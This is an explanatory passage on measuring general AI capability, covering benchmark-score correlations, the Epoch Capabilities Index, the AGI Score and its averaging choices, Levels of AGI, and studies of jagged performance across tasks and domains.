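### Why models' scores rise together

The size of the first component in these studies is hard to interpret because several things besides a shared ability make models' scores rise together. Most obviously, later models are better at nearly everything, so any sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between benchmarks.

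This effect can be strong. Suppose four models appear each year for three years, and their average score on each of two tests is 20 in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Within each year, one model is 5 points above average on both tests, one is 5 below on both, and the other two are each 5 above on one test and 5 below on the other. The two tests are therefore uncorrelated among models of the same year, but across all 12 models their correlation is 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variance. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged four to sixteen, which is one reason IQ tests compare people with others of the same age.

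Zhu and Krakauer both tried to correct for this by estimating how each benchmark's scores rise with release date and analysing only the differences from that trend. In Krakauer's 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate of this change is very uncertain, ranging from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. In both studies a single factor still passed the test against chance, so release dates probably explain some of the general factor but not all of it. Zhu points out that the correction may remove too much, because newer models really are more capable.

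Model size has a similar effect. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters correlated 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns found that controlling for size reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. A researcher who studies many tiny models and a few very large ones will therefore find a stronger general factor than one who studies only the leading models.

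Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If many tests draw on the same text, training a model on more of it, or on a cleaner version, will raise its scores on all those tests. The scores could then correlate even if models don't use a common ability to answer the questions.

Developers know which benchmarks buyers and journalists look at, and can prepare their models for them. Preparing a model for several popular benchmarks together will strengthen the correlations between their scores, though preparing it for only one may weaken them.

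Finally, the models aren't a random sample of any population. Krakauer's 39 came from a handful of companies, and many were successive versions of the same product. Zhu's 96 configurations included several settings of the same model. Keeping one setting per model raised the first factor's share to about 90%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as a separate case. Statisticians can generalise from a sample of adults to other adults, but nobody can specify the population of possible AI systems that these models are supposed to represent.

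The correlations hold despite these problems, so a buyer choosing among current models can reasonably expect one that does well on several benchmarks to do well on another. But the correlations are poor evidence that one mechanism inside the models produces all the scores. Thomson's dice raised the same difficulty for human test scores, and for models the shared dates, data and targets make it worse.

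### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model, mainly to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Older models have no results on recent benchmarks, and testing a new model on an old benchmark is often pointless because the model would get nearly everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and predict the model's score as

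score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predictions fit the known scores as closely as possible.

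In a small invented example, every slope is 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 73% | 50% | not taken | 1 |
| 2024 model | not taken | 88% | 27% | 3 |
| 2026 model | not taken | not taken | 50% | 4 |

The 2022 model scores 73% on the easy test, so its capability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty of 0. It scores 50% on the medium test, so that test has a difficulty of 1. The 2024 model scores 88% on the medium test, which puts its capability 2 units above the difficulty, at 3. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above the model's capability, at 4. The 2026 model scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. The 2022 and 2026 models are therefore 3 units apart, although they have no test in common.

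Ho and colleagues fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before giving a model an ECI. It also runs its own tests, because developers may publish only their best results.

The published index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts Astra at 167. Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 is almost as large as GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale has no maximum, and because it has no meaningful zero, it makes no sense to say that Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Existing scores can also shift slightly when Epoch adds new results.

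One ECI point corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, with an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a practice version of a mathematics competition but only 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A few more points might raise one score a lot and the other only a little. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. This roughly links the index to human work, but only for tasks like METR's.

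The ECI can't show that models have a single general ability, because its formula assumes they do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number doesn't fully describe a model, but defend the assumption by its results. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81% of the variance on average. The exceptions follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while several Gemini models did the opposite. In an analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch's Greg Burnham found a second component that he named "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

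Two models with the same ECI can therefore suit different jobs. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which still measure a model only relative to other models. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 handles mathematics benchmarks as well as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the general score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would stay the same. The choice matters less when one model leads on almost everything than when two models have different strengths, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

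### A perfect general factor without a human level

If all these problems disappeared and every benchmark correlated perfectly with every other, the general factor would account for all the differences in the models' scores. It still wouldn't follow that any model had reached, or failed to reach, a human level.

| Test-taker | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 5 |
| Middle model | 60 | 10 |
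| Strong model | 90 | 15 |
| Person | 50 | 50 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, since each gain of 30 points on Test 1 comes with a gain of 5 on Test 2. The strong model is the best of the models on both tests, but it scores 40 points above the person on Test 1 and 35 below on Test 2. Its profile is extremely uneven, or "jagged", by human standards, although the general factor among the models is as strong as it could be.

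This is possible because a correlation measures only how closely scores rise and fall together, not how high they are. If every model gained 70 points on Test 2, their scores on that test would be 75, 80 and 85. The correlation would still be perfect, but the strong model would beat the person on both tests. No analysis of the correlations among models could distinguish these two situations.

Placing the person on the models' scale doesn't settle whether the person outscores the strong model. A plain average of the original scores gives the strong model 52.5 and the person 50. But rescaling the tests for a principal component analysis puts the person's 50 on Test 2 almost ten standard deviations above the models' average, because the models differ so little on that test. Adding the two rescaled scores gives the person about 9.4 and the strong model 2.4. Both methods rank the three models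 in the same order, but the plain average puts the strong model above the person and the rescaled sum puts it below.

Haznitrama and colleagues made a real comparison of this kind. Besides their factor analysis, they gave ten models reasoning puzzles that involve completing a three-by-three grid of either character strings or pictures. With a choice of eight answers, GPT-5 solved 54% of the text puzzles, above the human average of 43%, but only about 28% of the picture puzzles, far below the human average of 81%. Even the best model on the picture puzzles solved only about half of them.

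The comparison is rough because only nine people took the text version, the figure for the picture version comes from an earlier study, and the two versions used different puzzles. Newer models have since overtaken all ten. But the reversal is far too large for small differences in procedure to explain, and it occurred in models that belong to a population with a strong general factor. The models' combined scores on these puzzles and two other psychological tests correlated 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. Scores on the picture puzzles alone correlated only 0.09 with that average, though ten models are too few for a precise estimate.

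The reversal also explains why people don't fit easily on a scale like the ECI. The index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that took it, so it would rate the picture puzzles as harder than the text ones, although people find them easier. If someone did much better on the picture puzzles than on the text ones, no single value of *C* would fit both scores.

On a common scale, people and models with the same overall score would therefore have to show roughly the same pattern across the tests, at least on average. Psychologists check for this when they compare groups of people, because otherwise the same total can represent different abilities. Adding a few human scores to the data wouldn't be enough to establish it, and neither would a general factor found only among models. Without that evidence, the ECI can be used to rank Astra above GPT-5 in capability across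 the benchmarks Epoch uses, but not to assign either model a human-equivalent level.

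## The AGI Score and the problem of averaging unlike abilities

The Epoch index ranks models against one another but can't show how any of them compares with a human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score measures progress towards this standard from 0 to 100%. The score covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, each worth 10%.

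GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. In this table, 100 means full marks for an ability.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 40 | 100 |
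| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 40 |
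| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 30 | 30 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** |

The score for each ability is a sum of smaller scores. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, for planning and for judging what people know. It got half marks for finding the rule behind a set of examples, and none for working out a rule from feedback on its own attempts.

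The AGI Score has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples, and invite anyone to grade a system with the best tests available. Developers would find it hard to train for such a test, but two careful graders could reach different totals. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

GPT-5 scored zero for storage because its parameters don't change after training, so it keeps nothing from one session to the next. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but think storage will need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

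The 57% score is for GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a full AGI Score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd informally guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if its harness let it work as an agent. Newer models would probably also gain points for reasoning, since Claude Opus 5 has nearly mastered the original ARC puzzles.

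### Capability contortions

A new score for storage would depend on whether the grader counts notes that the software around a model saves for it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for using a strength in one ability to cover for a severe weakness in another. For example, a human assistant would remember a client's instructions from last month, but GPT-5 can follow them only if software puts the old conversation back into its context window for it to reread each time. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a job depends on weeks of accumulated detail.

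Their other example is searching for facts instead of recalling them. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, which tests models on very specific facts without internet access. A search tool reduces such errors, but it doesn't make the model's own recall more reliable or give the model a lasting memory of its own experience.

Identifying a contortion helps predict where a system will fail. The assistant, for example, will do well until the client's history outgrows the context window. But the workaround may still deserve credit, since lawyers also keep files and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. A test of what a product can achieve should include its memory software, but a test of what the model can do alone should not. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how much results can differ when only the harness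 changes.

### What an average assumes

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in mathematics make up exactly for ten lost in storage. This assumes a high degree of compensability, which is how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, allows much less compensation, and a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, allows even less.

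The next table keeps GPT-5's other nine scores the same and changes only storage.

| Storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 9 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 | 55 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes when a model that remembers nothing starts to remember a little. The geometric mean has the opposite fault, jumping from 0 to 39 with the first point of storage and then rising only to 61 if storage becomes perfect. The score therefore depends heavily on where the test places zero, which is partly arbitrary. A model that fails every storage question might have earned a point if the test had included an easier question.

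The right mean depends on how tasks combine abilities. Suppose an office gives a system ten kinds of task equally often, each kind needs a different one of the ten abilities, and the system's score for each ability is the percentage of those tasks it gets right. The system will then complete 57% of the tasks, which is the arithmetic mean of its scores. If every task instead needs all ten abilities, as running a long project might, a system that completely lacks one ability will fail every task. Real work falls somewhere between these two cases, so anyone who chooses a mean is making a claim about how real work combines abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer evidence for one mean over another.

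The strict means also give absurd results for some people. A profoundly deaf adult could score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero despite excellent reasoning, knowledge and memory. A strict mean is plausible only for abilities that general intelligence requires, and someone has to decide which those are before calculating the score.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that their total score can mislead. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, a comparison that fits poorly with an arithmetic mean. They say a form of amnesia would severely limit a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They therefore advise reporting a system's ability profile as well as its total.

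### Fourati's family of means

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability. To measure this, he uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

M(p) = [(*s*₁^p + … + *s*ₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean when p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. For a system that scores 90 and 10 on two abilities, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean 30, the harmonic mean 18 and the minimum 10. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 on all four. Fourati's combined measure averages the generalized mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, so it rewards systems whose abilities are both high and even.

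| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati used the earlier total of 58 for GPT-5, which fits a working memory score of 50 instead of 40. His geometric mean of 16 is surprising because GPT-5 has a zero for storage, and a single zero normally makes a geometric mean zero. The mean is 16 because Fourati replaces any score of zero with a small constant, or floor, of 0.000001 to keep the calculation from failing.

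Written as fractions, GPT-5's other nine scores multiply to about 0.009. Multiplying that by the floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives 0.16, or 16%. A floor of 0.001 would give 31%, and a floor of one trillionth would give 4%. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but a millionth is far too small for that. On a storage test with 50 questions, the smallest score above zero would be 2%, and using this as the floor would raise the geometric mean to 42%, although the model would have remembered nothing, as with the other floors.

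The combined measure is less sensitive because it averages over many values of p. With a floor of 0.001, it would rise from 24 to about 29. That is still a large change for an arbitrary constant alone to cause in a measure meant to be more reliable than a plain average.

Fourati cites other tests in support of the score of 24, but this support is weak because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. But among the benchmarks Fourati lists for the slightly newer GPT-5.1, scores range from 1% on one set of mathematics contest problems to 94% on another, so one could find a benchmark to match almost any total.

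The same choice of mean arises inside each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70 is a weighted arithmetic mean of five smaller scores. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean would reduce it to 19, and an unweighted one to 5, because GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to feedback. He takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated. But almost any profile, including a person's, will contain a zero if examiners divide abilities finely enough, so a geometric mean penalises a system partly for how finely its abilities are divided.

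### Human tests for machines

Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy by studying how people differ. If everyone passes a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Suppose an examiner asks 1,000 adults whether a cup left in a closed cupboard will still be there in an hour. They all say yes, so the question doesn't help tell them apart, and the examiner drops it. A machine that got that question wrong would have a serious weakness, but the remaining questions might not reveal it.

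Abilities that every healthy adult has can therefore barely show up in a hierarchy based on differences between people, however important those abilities are. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that leading language models often make mistakes few people would, such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes what g emphasises from the generality people look for in AGI, which is the ability to do many kinds of things.

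Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including tasks that nearly any adult can do. They test whether a system can tell if a video is physically possible, whether it invents facts and whether it remembers yesterday's conversation. Without such tasks, GPT-5 would have looked much closer to a person. But the statistics that support the hierarchy can't show that the list of such tasks is complete. The list doesn't include, for example, keeping to one purpose for several months as a separate ability.

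Other tests that are informative about people may tell us less about machines. Speed at simple judgements, for example, is a useful clue to a person's other mental abilities, but a machine's reaction time depends heavily on its hardware and on the software that delivers its answers. The AGI Score still gives one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly, the same as for planning.

Perception also affects more of the score than the equal weights suggest. Visual and auditory processing are two of the ten abilities, but working memory also includes tasks with pictures and sounds. GPT-5 lost ten points in the first two and another six in working memory, all on visual, auditory or mixed tasks. Those 16 points are more than a third of the 43 it lost, and more than it lost for storage. It may also have lost reasoning points because of poor perception. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models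 score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they receive the problems as text.

It is also unclear how a typical well-educated adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which takes more than a university degree. A graduate who can't keep a beat would score below 100%. If graduates averaged 85%, GPT-5's 57% would be closer to the human level than it appears. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts to measure AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. The AGI Score badly needs such comparisons because it defines AGI relative to people.

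### Reynolds's cluster of abilities

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights and a single day of testing treat intelligence as a checklist. He compares intelligence to a biological species, in which interbreeding and common ancestry keep many traits together, although the species' boundaries are fuzzy. In his view, general intelligence is likewise a cluster of abilities together with the processes that keep them working when conditions change.

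He first proposes giving central abilities more weight. His example weights include 14% for reasoning, 13% for mathematics, 7% for storage and 6% for speed. He bases them partly on how strongly each ability is related to g in people and partly on which abilities seem to support the others.

Reynolds criticises equal weighting because it treats a complete lack of storage too leniently, but his own weights reduce the importance of storage from 10% to 7% and would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64. This is the same problem as with human tests. An ability can be vital to everyone and still be only modestly related to differences in g. Reynolds says the weights are provisional and should be revised using experiments on AI systems. But even a very large weight wouldn't make storage indispensable. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would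 still score 44.

Second, he proposes testing whether abilities last. One measure checks whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses under altered conditions, and another checks whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts. The most useful measure tests retention. An examiner teaches the system something, tests it immediately, and tests it again in fresh sessions after a day, three days and a week. If it scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 40%, it has kept 75%, 50% and 50% of what it learned, an average of about 58%. This measures storage directly and doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

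Reynolds also suggests a way to tell a contortion from a genuine aid, which he calls compensation. The examiner weakens the supporting software, then removes it. In his example, two systems both start at 80% on a retrieval test. One falls to 45% and then 20%, so most of its original score depended on the software. The other falls only to 70% and then 65%, so the software was aiding an ability the system already had. The figures are invented, and Reynolds reports no tests of real models.

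The removal test shows how much a system depends on its software, but not whether that dependence makes it less intelligent. If a machine reliably keeps its memories in a separate file, deleting the file is more like H.M.'s operation than like taking away someone's diary. Reynolds wants to evaluate the model by itself, so for him the file is outside the system. Someone who counts the file as part of the system would reach a different result from the same test.

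### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) avoids a single percentage by separating performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it meets the standard for a given level of performance.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
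| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

These levels apply to both narrow and general systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level, while language models of around 2024 are general systems at only the Emerging level. Separating narrow from general systems prevents one kind of misleading score, because AlphaGo can't count as general however well it plays Go.

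But a general level still has to combine results from many tasks. Competent AGI requires reaching the 50th percentile on most of them, a rule that counts the tasks passed instead of averaging scores. Suppose one system is at the 60th percentile on six of ten tasks and fails the other four completely, while another is at the 49th percentile on all ten. If "most" means more than half, the first is Competent and the second isn't, although many employers would prefer the second. The rule ignores how badly a system fails, so a model with no long-term storage could qualify if most of the tasks didn't need it.

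Requiring success on every task would remove this kind of compensation. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar rule, under which a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family of abilities passes the threshold for that family. But if the thresholds were set at the human median, few people would pass. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Even if each pair correlated 0.5, roughly as human tests do, the figure would be about one in 11, assuming normal distributions. So a machine could be as capable as a typical adult and still fail.

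A more sensible rule might require at least a low minimum score on every essential ability and a median score on most of them. This would exclude a system that can't remember yesterday, without requiring the systems that qualify to be better rounded than nearly everyone. Someone would still have to choose the essential abilities and the minimum.

Generality also comes in more than two degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Morris and colleagues treat systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use five grades, one of which requires an agent to work successfully in most human cognitive domains. Five grades describe breadth more precisely, but the number of domains a system has mastered depends on how someone divides them. A system with poor vision falls short in one domain if vision counts as a single domain, but it may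 fall short in three if recognising objects, reading charts and judging distances count separately.

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. *Levels of AGI* specifies skilled adults as the comparison group but doesn't provide a fixed list of tasks, so two examiners could agree on everything a system can do and still assign it different levels.

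## Jagged performance and ability profiles

An ability profile lists a system's strengths and weaknesses without combining them into a single score. The profiles of AI systems look strange compared with a person's, because a model can do expert work on one task and fail at another that seems no harder. Such profiles are usually called "jagged", a term that comes from a 2023 experiment on management consultants.

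### Consultants with GPT-4

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, compared how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with and without GPT-4. Each consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short course on prompting.

About half the consultants (385) developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as dividing the market into customer groups and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 handled this kind of work well. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but details in the accompanying interview notes changed the answer.

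| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of shoe work, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Correct brand recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated 32% higher on average. The weaker consultants gained most. The gain in ratings was smaller when people with experience in footwear design rated only the creativity of the first answers, with the two AI groups 12% and 14% ahead.

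The AI groups answered the brand question correctly 19 percentage points less often than the control group, which was right 84.5% of the time. This is a relative drop of about 23%, not "19% less likely" as stated in the paper's abstract. The consultants who took the course did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. GPT-4 also made recommendations more coherent whether or not they were right, so a manager reading one would have had less reason to doubt it.

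The designers had revised the brand question until GPT-4 got it wrong when someone simply pasted in the material. The experiment therefore shows that such tasks exist and that experienced professionals don't reliably spot them, but not how common they are. The designers judged the two kinds of work to be equally hard for people, but nobody measured them on one scale of difficulty. The experiment also tested people using GPT-4, so part of the loss came from consultants trusting it too much.

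### From a jagged frontier to jagged intelligence

Dell'Acqua and his co-authors called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". One of them, Ethan Mollick, explains in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that the phrase described work whose difficulty for AI poorly matched human intuitions.

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote of "jagged intelligence", using "jagged" to describe the model, where it had previously described the work. His example was that models could solve complex mathematical problems and still answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. The strong correlations among models' benchmark scores don't contradict him, because they show only that models that do better than others on one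 benchmark tend to do better on the rest. Each model's abilities can still be uneven by human standards.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, applies the contrast to tasks of the same kind. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but a model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. Mitchell describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190, yet every model tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Newer models may do better, and the essay gives no human scores for comparison. Irrelevant numbers also mislead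 schoolchildren, so the result is stronger evidence that the models were inconsistent than that they differed from people in this respect.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how unevenly AI models perform across domains, using nine benchmarks and a common unit, the time a task takes people. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, by assuming that this chance falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks take people longer.

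For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or a web page, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

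Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an even wider contrast. On a set of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems then available succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

These estimates are rough because METR had to estimate many of the human times and often had only a model's total score to work from. A large gap can also come from a narrow weakness. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the benchmark of on-screen tasks, traces 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In some domains the measure doesn't work. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a video's length was a weak predictor of how hard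 the questions were.

The figures are also old for this field. If the horizon for computer use had kept doubling every four months, it would be more than 20 times longer by October 2026. But in a September 2026 version of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude".

### Why performance is uneven

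Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, blame jagged performance on uneven training data. Text and images record what people did, but seldom how they noticed a mistake, changed their minds or had an idea. Mineault and colleagues think models learn such abilities poorly as a result. They propose training on records of these mental processes, such as eye movements, people thinking aloud and brain activity.

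The main illustration is a request for a web app for practising three chess endgames in which the player can mate in one move. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote hundreds of lines of competent code for a board with movable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. In one of these, it was White's turn although Black was in check. The code had loaded a chess library that could have validated the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the movable pieces, but would probably notice that the app didn't work as requested.

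As further evidence, Mineault and colleagues find that the benchmarks AI companies report when they release a model seldom test these abilities. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they sorted abilities into three tiers using an earlier survey, and the survey's lowest tier consists of abilities that AI research has "rarely explored". Such abilities would be expected to have few benchmarks. The chess example is more convincing, though Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may already handle it.

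A second cause is that developers can reward some kinds of success automatically. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a proof or run a program. By contrast, it may take years to find out whether a business strategy worked. Planning a child's summer isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say exactly what score a good plan should get.

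METR's comparison fits this explanation only in part. Models were far ahead in programming and mathematics, as Toner would expect, but they were poor at on-screen tasks, even though software can also check whether those ended correctly. An automatic check helps only if a model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, and training mainly on text had given models few examples of how to click in the right place.

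One Useful Thing emphasises a third cause, missing memory, which is also why GPT-5 scored zero for storage in the AGI Score. Mineault and colleagues include lifelong learning among the abilities that training data leave out, but better data alone wouldn't fix this. Even if trained on a perfect record of how people learn on the job, a model whose parameters never change after deployment couldn't keep what it learned unless another part of the system stored it.

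The chess app also suggests a lack of self-monitoring, which matters most on long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never recovers from an error, its chance of success is p^n. At 99% per step, it succeeds on 37% of 100-step tasks. Under these assumptions, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be about 32% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

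Mineault and colleagues find that the ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, compared with 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They conclude that models now make far fewer errors per step but have not become much better at recovering from them, whereas people notice and correct their errors.

However, the human ratio also implies worse performance on short tasks. If a model and a person each succeed at half of all ten-hour tasks, these ratios mean that the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks, but the person would reach 80% only on 24-minute tasks. The person would do better than the model on tasks much longer than ten hours. METR also says that many of its human testers failed for reasons that don't apply to models. If those reasons had little to do with a task's length, they would flatten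 the human curve even if no one monitored their own work.

### Whether jaggedness will last

Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep failing in important ways. She gives three reasons besides the difficulty of checking some kinds of work. First, much of the information a job requires is never written down. A colleague of hers who manages research money at Georgetown University has to know which guidance is out of date, which official can grant an exception and whether to phone or email. Second, some settings contain opponents who try to mislead the system, which matters a great deal to an army but hardly at all to a scientist using AI in a laboratory. Third, many jobs that look purely mental depend on physical experience. An event planner can do most of the work on a screen, but will probably do it worse without walking through the venue.

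She also describes the opposite view. Some people expect AI systems that can take over any remote job without the employer adapting anything. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then remove its own remaining weaknesses. Her clearest example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Because the chart gives each model a single level, it can't show that a model is much better at some tasks than others.

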